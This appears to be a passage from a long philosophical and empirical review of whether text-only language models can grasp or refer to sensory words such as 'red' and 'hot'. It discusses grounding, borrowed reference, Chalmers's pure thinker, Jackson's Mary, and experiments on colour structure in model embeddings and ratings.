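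Real pictures and sentences don't pair off one to one. Thousands of pictures fit the words "a red car", and a single picture fits many captions. Huh and colleagues say that their proof strictly holds only when every kind of observation contains all the information about an event. They note that touch could convey the shapes of the objects in their main illustration but not the colours. When one source carries less information than another, they expect the match to cover only what the two share. So for sensory words, the hypothesis depends on how much of a sensation people put into writing.

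Colour meets this standard fairly well. Huh and colleagues arranged colours according to which ones appear together in images, and got roughly the same layout that Abdou and colleagues had found in language models. Both layouts resemble CIELAB.

For a broader test, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model. The score was the fraction of items that appeared in both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, so on average the lists shared between one and two items in ten. Unrelated embeddings would score about 0.01. They left open whether 0.16 reflects a good match obscured by noise or a poor match.

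Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that many measures of similarity between models rise when embeddings get longer or there are more layers to compare, even if the models have nothing in common. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. After the correction, measures of the embeddings' overall arrangement no longer rose steadily as models grew. On one common measure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models' embeddings matched in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart they were. If the same held for colour words, a language model would place orange next to red but not at the right distance.

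Koepke and colleagues tested the models on larger collections of items. With 1,024 items, a vision model and a language model scored 0.135 for agreement on each item's ten nearest neighbours. With 15 million, the score fell to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed well. In a small collection, both models may match a picture of a car with any other car because there is no closer match. In a large one, the vision model's closest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that text and images produce the same broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

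They also found that recent language models were no more aligned with vision than Huh and colleagues' trend predicted, and fell short of it on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues say they think poor captions explain much of this. When they used detailed captions written by people, more capable models again aligned better with vision (a correlation of 0.66), even when the captions were cut to about a tenth of their length. Their best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models trained on the same kind of data. But they used 1,024 items and ten neighbours in these comparisons, so they haven't answered Koepke and colleagues' point about fine detail.

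The evidence therefore favours a modest version of the hypothesis, in which text and images lead to similar broad groupings. That might be enough for a model to place scarlet among the reds, but not to learn how scarlet differs from crimson. The three studies compared whole images with whole captions, so they don't show whether the same is true of colour words.

### Models that learn from acting

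Some people think that meaning depends on using words to act, and that seeing alone would not be enough. Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, tested whether embeddings learned through action resemble those learned from text. They trained a simulated agent to follow 108 instructions in a simple grid world. Each instruction combined one of six phrases, such as "pick up" or "avoid", with one of six colours and one of three objects (a ball, box or key). The agent learned by copying a program that could already carry out the instructions. Its embeddings of the instructions started with no information about meaning and changed only in ways that helped it act correctly.

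Milano and Nolfi then compared each instruction's 15 nearest neighbours in the agent with its 15 nearest neighbours in other models. The agent shared about 70% of them with the language models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, compared with 13% for random embeddings. It shared far fewer with BERT (35%) and with CLIP (31%), a model trained on images and captions. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek shared between 83% and 93% with one another.

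The result is evidence that learning to act and learning to predict text can organise the same instructions in similar ways, but we can learn little from it about colour in particular. Each instruction has 12 others that differ from it in only one element, such as "pick up the red ball" and "pick up the blue ball". A system that only counted the elements two instructions share could therefore find many of the same 15 neighbours. The agent also had to tell red from blue, but its tasks didn't reward it for treating some colours as more alike than others. Milano and Nolfi say that their measures don't directly test causal grounding.

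### Does the right kind of cause concede the point?

Ramidi and Scharp accept that embeddings from different sources share a structure, but reject the idea that it reveals the fundamental nature of reality. One of their reasons is that words for imaginary things share this structure too. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English embeddings, and the same is true of their Portuguese equivalents.

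Another reason comes from the philosopher John Locke's example about temperature. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both into water at room temperature, the water feels cold to the warm hand and hot to the cool one. The water is at one temperature, so "hot" and "cold" partly describe how people respond to it. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that the shared structure reflects the world as humans experience it. That is arguably the structure a learner needs for sensory words.

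Their account of grounding says that a language model's words have meaning if the words have the right patterns of co-occurrence and those patterns "are caused in the right way". The causes run from things in the world, through people's experience of them, to the text people write and the embeddings a model learns from it.

Suppose a machine printing random letters happened to produce an exact copy of a model's training text. A second model trained on the copy in the same way would have the same embeddings, and so the same relations among its words. But nobody's experience of red things would have caused those relations, so on Ramidi and Scharp's account, "red" would have a meaning in the first model but not in the second.

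The condition therefore concedes that, if the two models differ in meaning, relations among words are not enough by themselves, and Harnad is right that meaning needs a link to something other than words. In this account, though, the link runs through the eyes and skin of the people who wrote the text, and need not run through the system's own senses. Floridi and colleagues describe almost the same chain of causes, but conclude that models get round the grounding problem without solving it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a second-hand link counts as grounding.

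The condition may also be too easy to meet. If the counts in the sunset table came from real text, human experience would have caused them in much the same way, yet few people would say that a three-row table grasps the word "red". Ramidi and Scharp only sketch which causes are the right ones. One way to exclude the table is to require that a system also use the pattern to draw conclusions, which brings back conceptual role. On that combined view, a model grasps "red" to the extent that it reasons correctly with the word and that people's experience of red shaped the reasoning.

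### What is the map a map of?

The main objection to all these accounts is that the relations among words may not determine what the words describe. In the invented example, "red" and "orange" are close together and "blue" is far from both. "Warm", "hot" and "cold" could form the same pattern, as could "oak", "beech" and "gravel", so the three similarities alone don't show that the words describe colours.

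The problem arises even for the word "and", which Piantadosi and Hill use to illustrate how a symbol gets its meaning from its role. In logic, a symbol means "and" if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way. Suppose a system has the symbols P, Q and @, and a rule that P @ P gives P and every other combination gives Q. If P means true and Q means false, @ means "and", because "and" gives true only when both sides are true. But if P means false and Q means true, @ means "or", because "or" gives false only when both sides are false. The rule fits both readings. People know which reading is right for their own words because they generally assert what they believe to be true, which is a fact about how they use the symbols and not part of the rule.

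Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same doubt about language models with their vector grounding problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects it to the disjunction problem, an old puzzle about how a mental state comes to represent one thing rather than another that correlates with it. An embedding of "red" correlates both with red things and with whatever leads people to write "red". The paper argues that measuring how well two sets of embeddings match can't determine which of these an embedding represents.

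Søgaard would reply that three colours are too few. A full vocabulary connects "red" to blood, rust, embarrassment and stop signs, and each connection rules out some wrong readings. These connections would soon exclude "oak" and "gravel". It is harder to rule out a reading that keeps every word about colour but swaps the colours around, as in the old puzzle of someone who sees green where others see red. Relations could be enough to exclude such a swap if the arrangement of colours is so asymmetrical that turning or flipping the map always produces a mismatch. But if some swap leaves every relation unchanged, a model could get all the relations right and its map would still not show which colour "red" names.

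## Views between the two: partial grasp and borrowed reference

If the colours could be swapped without changing any relation among words, something other than those relations must determine which colour "red" names. Many philosophers think that a word's history and the knowledge of other speakers often determine what a person refers to when using it. If the same is true of language models, a text-only model could refer to red even if it knew very little about the colour.

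### Borrowing reference from other speakers

The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, and may know only that each is a kind of tree. But if such a person points at an elm and says "that's a beech", they have said something false, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam explained this by saying that they use the word for whichever trees the experts would call beeches. Colour words can work the same way. Someone who knows only that cerise is a colour can still order a cerise scarf, and the shop has made a mistake if it sends a green one.

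In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this idea to language models. They imagine ants crawling through sand in a pattern that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence to someone. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, since Gödel proved this.

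Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and that sentence was false. He has never met Peano and knows nothing that would distinguish Peano from Gödel, so his knowledge can't be what makes his word "Peano" refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think it refers to Peano because a chain of uses runs from the people who knew Peano to the sentence Luke read. A model trained on the same sentence is at the end of the same chain. They conclude that a lack of experience with Peano, or with apples, is not a good reason to deny that a model's words refer.

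Putnam's best-known example shows how much a word's reference can depend on its history. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets said the same things about "water" but were referring to different liquids.

We can adapt this to the problem of swapped colours. Suppose some swap of colours preserves every relation. Everything on a second planet has the swapped colours, and people there write exactly the same text as we do. Models trained in the same way on the two planets' texts would be identical. But if history fixes reference, "red" would name one colour in our model and a different colour in theirs. History would then settle what "red" refers to without giving either model extra information, and neither model could identify which planet its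 text came from.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose words it uses, as Luke does and the ants don't. Belonging might require drawing some of the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but they expect language models to be able to learn such connections between words. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

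Intentions are a harder problem. The philosopher Saul Kripke said that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this condition against Mandelkern and Linzen. If Luke refers to Peano partly because he intends to use the name as others do, a model with no intentions can't refer in the same way. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection, and they argue that the intention can't be very demanding, because young children refer to things without thinking about reference or communities. They leave open whether a model could have even an implicit intention to use words as others do.

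They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends his replies, and he gradually learns to use it well. They expect most people to agree that he can refer to Peano. This is a good reason to think that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference. However, readers may be assuming that Izzy has ordinary human intentions, and they might doubt that a model has them.

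### How a state inside a model could stand for heat

To answer their vector grounding problem, Coelho Mollo and Millière first separate five things that researchers have called grounding, which this table illustrates with the word "hot":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and what it stands for | A state inside a model and actual heat |
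| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Hot" and the memory of a burn |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Hot" and "cold" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' interpretations | Two diners agreeing that "hot" means spicy |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | "Hot" and a table of safe bath temperatures |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem, because the other kinds connect representations to more representations. They apply this criticism to Harnad's own solution too. Connecting "hot" to the memory of a burn doesn't explain what makes that memory about heat. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

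Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state for carrying that information, which makes doing so its function. Smoke has no such function, so it can't misrepresent anything, but a state that has one can misrepresent by failing at it. For example, some cells in the brain respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because detecting edges helped animals survive. When an optical illusion makes them respond to an edge that isn't there, they fail at that function.

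They think language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Hot kettles burn people, people write about it, and the text affects what a model learns. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on an equally indirect chain.

It is harder to show that a text-only model meets the second condition, since predicting the next token is a task about text. Their main answer is that developers train chatbots further on people's preferences. Suppose one answer says a 60°C bath is safe, another correctly says it isn't, and the people comparing them prefer the correct one. Training then strengthens the internal states that helped produce that answer. Those states acquire the function of carrying information about hot water, and whether they succeed depends on what hot water does. A model can therefore make mistakes about heat and still have states that stand for it.

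More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. The model developed an internal record of the board, and when researchers changed a piece in that record, its predictions changed to fit the new position. Keeping track of the board was an efficient way to predict the moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that most writing doesn't follow such strict rules, so they expect this to happen only in limited areas.

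The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that preference training contributes relatively little to what models can do, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states were about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what a system can do is a separate matter from whether its states are about anything, since the internal states of simple animals can stand for things without producing any impressive behaviour.

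*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more serious problem. It argues that training on text produces states that represent which words appear together, and that further training makes them represent what people believe instead. For example, a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature, so some people think it *is* colder. If the people rating a model's answers make this mistake, training will reward the model for making it too. The model's state could then be described as having the function of tracking temperature and failing, or as correctly tracking what the raters believe. Training rewards the answers that raters approve of, whether or not they are true, so it is hard to see what makes the first description right. The difference matters less for claims about how things feel, since people's judgements are our main evidence for those.

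### Why images and bodies might not help

If a text-only model can meet both conditions, then neither image training nor a body is necessary for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that they are not sufficient either. They consider CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, a poor candidate for reference because its training rewarded only correct matches.

They make a similar point about SayCan, a robot in which a language model breaks spoken instructions into simple actions. The model received no further training based on whether the robot succeeded, so putting it in a robot didn't change what its states stood for. Adding a thermometer without such training would have given the model temperature readings, but its states would have gained no new function.

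The result is different when training depends on the success of a robot's actions. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training includes images, language and records of movement. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot choose actions that work.

Surprisingly, this account makes CLIP a worse candidate for referring to red than a text-only chatbot that can't recognise anything, even though CLIP can match the words "a red car" with a suitable photograph. It is also debatable whether matching captions is only a task about captions and images, because whether "a red car" fits a photograph usually depends on what was in front of the camera. Success at the task therefore seems to depend on the world at least as much as a rater's approval does. Even if Coelho Mollo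 and Millière are right about reference, their argument doesn't imply that images are useless for recognition.

### Is referring to heat the same as grasping "hot"?

Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, so reference doesn't guarantee much relational knowledge. Similarly, few people would say that a thermometer grasps the word "hot", but it arguably meets conditions like Coelho Mollo and Millière's, because its reading carries information about temperature, as its makers designed it to.

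A model might also have the knowledge without the reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose parameters, by coincidence, exactly match those of a trained chatbot. They say its states would stand for nothing because it has no history of learning. But it would be just as useful as the trained chatbot to a parent asking how hot a baby's bath should be. If grasping "hot" means knowing how heat relates to other things, the two models seem to grasp it equally well, even though only the trained one refers to heat.

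*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that it would meet Harnad's objection that a model's words have meaning only for the people who read them, though it would not show how much the model grasps. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this limit, and compare a model's states to brain cells that represent edges without understanding them. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a related criticism of Mandelkern and Linzen's approach, arguing that the history of a model's words explains how they connect to earlier human uses but does not give a complete account of reference.

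"Hot" can describe an object's temperature or how something feels. A speaker can defer to people with thermometers about temperature, much as Putnam's speaker defers to experts about trees. There is no such expert on the feeling, but people can still refer to feelings they have never had. For example, someone who has never had a migraine can talk about the flashing lights that some people see before one. So a text-only model might be able to refer to the feeling of heat as well as to high temperatures, without knowing what heat feels like.

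The philosopher Diego Marconi offers a way to describe what is missing. According to *lexical competence*, a summary of his work, he thinks standard theories explain what sentences mean by relying on the meanings of words, while saying too little about the words themselves. He therefore studies people's ability to use words. Marconi (1995), in *On the Structure of Lexical Competence*, divides this ability into two parts:

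- Inferential competence is knowledge of how words relate to other words. Someone with this competence can infer from "the pan is hot" that it isn't cold and that they shouldn't pick it up with bare hands.
- Referential competence is knowledge of how words relate to the world through perception. Someone with this competence can hold a hand near the pan and correctly call it hot.

These correspond closely to relational knowledge and recognition. Referential competence is an ability, so it differs from reference itself. Putnam's speaker refers to beeches but can't identify one. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a text-only model is in a similar position with "hot". It can have borrowed reference and a good deal of inferential competence, but no referential competence. Training on photographs would help it apply "red" to things but help less with "hot", because a photograph can show steam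 or glowing metal but not warmth.

*Inferential and referential lexical semantic competence* reviews research on patients with brain damage and finds support for a double dissociation, in which either ability can be impaired while the other is largely spared. In *The computational modeling of inferential and referential competence*, Calzavarini and Lieto note that Marconi's distinction might only classify behaviour, but say recent research suggests that the two competences depend on partly different brain systems. This makes it more plausible that a model could have one competence without the other. But a patient who lost an ability after learning words normally is not good evidence that someone could learn words without that ability.

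### Chalmers's argument that thinking doesn't require senses

A critic could accept all this and still say that a text-only system can't have concepts, because every concept ultimately depends on the senses. Chalmers argues against a general form of this objection, which he calls the sense-thought thesis. It says that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense, so someone who loses their senses could still think. Chalmers asks whether the thesis is true of every possible thinker, not just humans. Aquinas, for instance, thought that human thought depends on the senses but that angels can think without them.

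A single possible exception would refute the thesis, and Chalmers proposes one that he calls a pure thinker. It can think but has never had any senses, including bodily ones, and can't form mental images. The idea resembles the "floating man" imagined by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. This man comes into existence fully formed in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching, and Avicenna says he would still know that he exists. But the floating man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs. It starts by judging that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

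Chalmers argues that a pure thinker seems conceivable, and that we should treat what seems conceivable as possible unless we find a reason not to, which he calls a defeater. For example, someone who knew no chemistry could imagine water without hydrogen, but the discovery that water is H₂O shows that this is impossible. We might similarly discover that thinking has a hidden nature that involves the senses.

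Chalmers considers five theories that might provide a defeater. Each has a weak version, in which some thought depends on a particular factor, and a strong version, in which all thought does. Only the strong versions would rule out a pure thinker.

| Theory | What all thought depends on, in the strong version | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concept empiricism | Sensory experience or representation | This is implausible for *two*, and evidence about humans wouldn't rule out other kinds of thinker |
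| Externalism | Relations to the environment | This is plausible for *water*, but not for someone working out two plus two without relying on other people |
| Extended mind | Active use of tools outside the head | His own argument for extended minds, with Andy Clark, assumes that some thinking happens without such tools |
| Embodied mind | Processes in the body | Recent reviews favour the weak version |
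| Enactive mind | Physical action | Arithmetic may require mental action, but probably not bodily action |

Chalmers says his answers are "far from conclusive". A committed concept empiricist could object that the being he imagines only does something like thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that a being that meets all our ordinary conditions for thinking is thinking, and that even if it weren't, schminking would be in many ways just as good. This is convincing for arithmetic, where it is hard to say what schminking would lack.

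His conclusion is about what is possible, not about how minds usually develop. He thinks a human born without any senses would very likely never learn to think. He claims only that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove they can't think, not that he has shown they do.

### What a thinker without senses could know about red

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could have the concepts of an object, a cause and a law of nature, and could therefore consider the hypothesis that some unknown quantities are related in a particular way. If the relations were those among the colours, the hypothesis would be about colour. Chalmers calls this kind of thinking structuralist. For example, a pure thinker could suppose that there is a family of qualities that vary in three ways, with one quality lying between two others, but it would not know that the middle one looks orange.

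A pure thinker couldn't have an ordinary concept of water or of Barack Obama, since nothing connects it to either. Chalmers then adds the ability to understand and produce language, which makes the thinker more like a language model. This "pure thinker/talker" could read about Obama and begin to think about him by borrowing reference from the people who wrote the text. Chalmers suggests that two identical thinker/talkers, one here and one on Twin Earth, would use the word "water" to refer to different liquids.

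Chalmers holds that human concepts have two tiers, one that comes mainly from experience and one that comes from the concept's role in reasoning. Colour concepts depend largely on the first tier, and logical and mathematical concepts on the second. A thinker without senses has most of the second tier but little of the first, so even with language it can have only part of the concept *red*.

Chalmers concedes that sensory representation is, or at least can be, part of the concept *red*. If it is an essential part, a text-only system must have a different concept for the same word, but if it is only a possible part, the system could share our concept and understand it less fully. He speaks of incomplete understanding, which fits the second reading better.

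Chalmers doubts that the missing part would make much difference to a powerful model's answers. He notes that the text-only and image-trained versions of GPT-4 got similar scores on standardised tests such as law exams. Those scores are weak evidence about colour concepts, but he also gives a more general argument. If you described every image in a training set in complete detail as text, a powerful enough text-only model could extract the same information. Its answers to typed questions should then be about as good as an image-trained model's.

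This leads to a puzzle that Chalmers leaves open. A person's brain processes sight and language very differently, but a model receives both as sequences of numbers and may process them in similar ways, so it seems strange that it could gain a sensory concept from an image file but not from an equivalent text file. Perhaps neither text-only nor image-trained models can have sensory concepts, or perhaps images have a special role inside image-trained models. Chalmers tentatively prefers a third answer, that processing a full text version of an image might count as a sort of sensing. If so, his limit would not apply to every text-only model, though ordinary writing contains very little such text.

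### What Mary gains when she sees red

Jackson's story of Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any, separates experiential knowledge from everything else a person can know about red. Jackson used it to argue that some facts are not physical. If Mary already knows every physical fact and still learns a new one when she sees red, the new fact can't be physical. He later rejected this argument, and *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identifies nine controversial assumptions in it. Replies to the argument give different accounts of what Mary is missing, and so of what a text-only model might be missing.

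The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis say that Mary learns no new facts but gains the ability to imagine red, remember it and recognise it by sight. If they are right, a text-only model needn't be missing any facts about red. A camera could give the model a form of recognition, but it is less clear what would count as imagining red. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* objects that Mary has these abilities only because she knows what red looks like, so the knowledge can't consist of the abilities.

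Earl Conee says Mary gains acquaintance with red, a kind of knowledge that is neither a fact nor an ability. Someone can read everything about Sydney and still not know the city the way a visitor does. On this account, no text could give a model what Mary gains, and neither could a camera unless the model had visual experiences.

Others say that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Someone who knows that Bruce Wayne is tall might later learn that Batman is tall, which is the same fact if they are the same man. Likewise, Mary already knew the facts about seeing red, but she can now think about them with a phenomenal concept, a concept of an experience in terms of what it is like to have it. On this view, a text-only model could be right about everything it said about red and still lack one way of thinking about it. But philosophers disagree about whether a person needs the experience to have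 the concept. In *Notes to Qualia* (2019), Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill report that Derek Ball thinks Mary could have such concepts before leaving her room, even without a linguistic community to borrow them from.

Daniel Dennett denies that Mary learns anything when she first sees red. He thinks that if she knew everything physical about colour vision, she would already know exactly what to expect. If he is right, complete physical information would be enough for experiential knowledge. This wouldn't help an actual language model much, because its training text is very far from complete.

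Mary has other advantages over a text-only model. She has seen black, white and grey and felt heat and cold, so she knows what it is like to have sensations and is missing only some of them. A model may have no experiences at all. So even if Mary could understand red in her room, it wouldn't follow that a model could.

The philosopher Janet Levin argues that seeing a colour for the first time teaches a person new facts about it, including how similar it is to other colours. Michael Tye replies that Mary could have learned those facts in her room, for instance that red is more like orange than like green. His reply works for Mary because Jackson stipulates that she has complete information. A text-only model has only what people happened to write, and experiments can test whether that was enough for it to learn how similar colours are to one another.

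## Whether models recover the structure of colour from text

If a text-only model has learned that red is more like orange than like green, its embeddings should reflect this. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues tested this by comparing how similar 18 colour words are to one another in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with how close the corresponding colours are in CIELAB, a perceptual colour space.

These models process text in layers, each of which adjusts the embeddings from the layer before. When the colour words appeared in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA had a Kendall's tau of 0.23 to 0.26, and the average over all layers was 0.16 to 0.20. RoBERTa reached 0.33 when given the colour words alone.

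A tau of 0.25 means that when two pairs of colours are compared, the pair that is more alike in CIELAB is also more alike in a model's embeddings about five times in eight, compared with four in eight for random embeddings. The match is weak, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours among the words, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The models matched CIELAB mostly on broad groups of colours. In both BERT and CIELAB, the colours nearest to violet included purple, lavender and pink, and the farthest included olive, black and grey. Within a group, the models did not reliably put the colours in the right order.

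Simple methods can recover much of this pattern from how often words occur together. Pointwise mutual information, calculated from word counts, scored between 0.11 and 0.17. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed embedding, scored 0.23, almost as high as the largest version of BERT, at 0.24. Larger versions of BERT generally did better than smaller ones, and the smallest scored 0.08.

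Words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched worse, and words that describe many different things matched better. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this to a finding by Gibson and colleagues that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds tend to be cool. Words that appeared more often in statements like "the banana is yellow" matched no better, although such statements seem the most direct way to learn about colour from text.

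### Where a score of 0.76 comes from

Abdou and colleagues also reported much higher scores when they trained a linear mapping to predict a colour's position in CIELAB from an embedding. For each of the three axes, the mapping multiplies every number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. They trained it on five-sixths of the 330 colour chips, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every chip. The score is the share of the variation in the chips' positions that the mapping predicted, minus the share it predicted when they shuffled the chips' colours. The best layer scored 0.76 in BERT and 0.78 in ELECTRA, while the tables of word counts scored between 0.70 and 0.72.

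A chip is a piece of coloured card and has no embedding, so the researchers built one from the names that 51 people had given it. If 30 people called a chip red and 21 called it orange, its embedding is 30/51 of the embedding of "red" plus 21/51 of the embedding of "orange". A linear mapping sends such a mixture to the same mixture of the two words' positions, so this chip lands about 40% of the way from "red" to "orange". That is probably a good estimate of the chip's colour, but the 40% came from people looking at the chip.

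The method would work about as well if the embeddings of "red" and "orange" were random numbers. With about a thousand weights for each axis, a linear mapping can send 18 unrelated embeddings to any 18 positions. The test chips have the same 18 names as the training chips, so the test includes no new words.

Shuffling the chips' colours doesn't solve this problem, because it removes the information from the survey along with any in the embeddings. A better control, which Abdou and colleagues didn't include, would keep the survey's mixtures and replace each word's embedding with random numbers. The small gap between BERT and the tables of word counts suggests that the quality of the embeddings has little effect on the score, and that most of the 0.76 comes from how people named the chips. The weaker similarity scores are better evidence, because they compare one embedding per word with one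 colour per word.

### Asking models to rate colours

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked three of OpenAI's models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours from 0 to 1, rather than examining embeddings. The prompt identified each colour by its hex code, which specifies the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour on a screen, and included three examples with human ratings, such as 0.76 for a reddish orange and a yellowish orange. The researchers averaged ten ratings for each pair and compared the averages with people's similarity ratings of 14 colours in a 1954 study.

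Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) reported a Pearson correlation of 0.84 between GPT-4's colour ratings and people's. Their 2023 preprint gave 0.89, which may have been a copying mistake, because it gave the same figure and margin of error for loudness. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 both scored above 0.6. Their scores are lower but more relevant to whether models can recover the structure of colour from text, because GPT-4 also trained on images.

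The researchers then used multidimensional scaling, a method that turns a table of similarities into a map by placing similar items close together. The map made from GPT-4's ratings showed the colour wheel.

They ran similar tests on five other kinds of sensation. The table gives the highest correlation for each in the journal version. Timbre is the quality that makes a cello sound different from a flute playing the same note.

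| Sensation | What the model received | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Frequencies of 25 tones | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | Decibel levels of 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | Hex codes of 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbols for 16 consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | Names of 10 flavours, such as "quinine" | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | Names of 12 instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

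The models did best on the three kinds of sensation described to them by a physical measurement, and worst on the three described only by names or symbols. Someone who had never heard a sound could guess by subtraction that tones of 71 and 74 decibels sound less alike than tones of 71 and 72.

Measurements can't be the whole explanation, though. People tend to hear notes an octave apart as alike, even though one has twice the frequency of the other, and the models' similarity ratings also rose at that distance. Low scores can also reflect disagreement among people. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings of consonants correlated at only 0.63, so GPT-4's 0.57 is close to the best score to expect.

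### Naming colours in English and Russian

Marjieh and colleagues also had the models name the 330 colour chips from their hex codes, choosing from a list of 15 names. They compared the models' answers with those of 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers, who saw the colours on a screen.

The researchers scored the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often the model and the people agree about whether two chips have the same name. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 is the average for random naming. GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, compared with 0.39 and 0.35 for GPT-3. The English speakers scored about 0.75 against people in an earlier laboratory study, so GPT-4 agreed with people noticeably less than people agreed with each other. For example, GPT-4 chose "turquoise" as the main name for 46 chips, while people chose it for only 15.

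Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). GPT-4 divided the blues in a similar way when asked in Russian, but it put the boundary in a different place, using *siniy* for 18 colour chips and *goluboy* for 33, while people used them for 29 and 26. GPT-3.5 also distinguished light from dark blue, which suggests that a model can learn the distinction without images.

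The models received the same codes in both languages, so the difference between their English and Russian answers must come from what they learned about the two languages. The language of the question may change how a model represents the colours. A simpler explanation is that the model represents the colours the same way in both languages and has learned where each language puts the boundaries between colours.

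### The hex-code objection

A hex code is a measurement of light, so a model that receives one instead of a word may be able to calculate how close two colours are. The codes for red, orange and blue are #FF0000, #FFA500 and #0000FF, or (255, 0, 0), (255, 165, 0) and (0, 0, 255) in decimal. The straight-line distance is 165 between red and orange, 361 between red and blue, and 397 between orange and blue. A program with no data on colour words could therefore calculate that red is closer to orange than to blue.

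The same is true of the colour wheel. As the colour on a screen changes from red through yellow, green and blue and back to red, the three numbers in its code trace a closed loop. Any system that compares the numbers will find the loop, so GPT-4's wheel is not evidence that it learned the arrangement from people's descriptions of colours.

To test the objection, Marjieh and colleagues replaced the codes with other kinds of input and asked GPT-4 for ratings again:

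| Input | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Hex codes | 0.84 |
| Colour names | 0.79 |
| Images of the two colours | 0.77 |
| Words that people associated with each colour | 0.53 |

The result for colour names is the best reply to the objection. GPT-4 did almost as well when given names as when given measurements of the colours, and slightly better than when given images. With images, however, it gave only one rating per pair and had no examples to follow.

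But some of the names were obscure, such as "guppie green" and "vivid gamboge", and the researchers took them from a website that gives a name for each hex code. Such names probably appear in text mainly beside their codes, so GPT-4 could have recalled the codes and calculated its ratings from them. This explanation works less well for the associated words, where GPT-4's ratings still followed people's to some extent, but much less closely.

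A further experiment makes it less likely that models only recall colour codes. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model sixty named colour codes from one part of the colour range and asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The model did just as well (36%) when they rotated the whole colour space, which gave each name an unfamiliar code but kept the relations among the colours. It couldn't have remembered the new codes from web pages, so it must have used the examples to work out where other colours belonged. This suggests that it had learned how the named colours are related.

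In other cases, models seem to depend on memorised codes. When Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT-4 CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes, its similarity ratings remained good but its colour naming got worse. They think this is because hex codes are very common in the web pages it was trained on.

Some newer tests make the model produce the hex code. In *ColorRef* (2026), a model has to guess the code from a person's description of a colour. The model isn't given a measurement, but its success still depends on having learned which codes go with which words.

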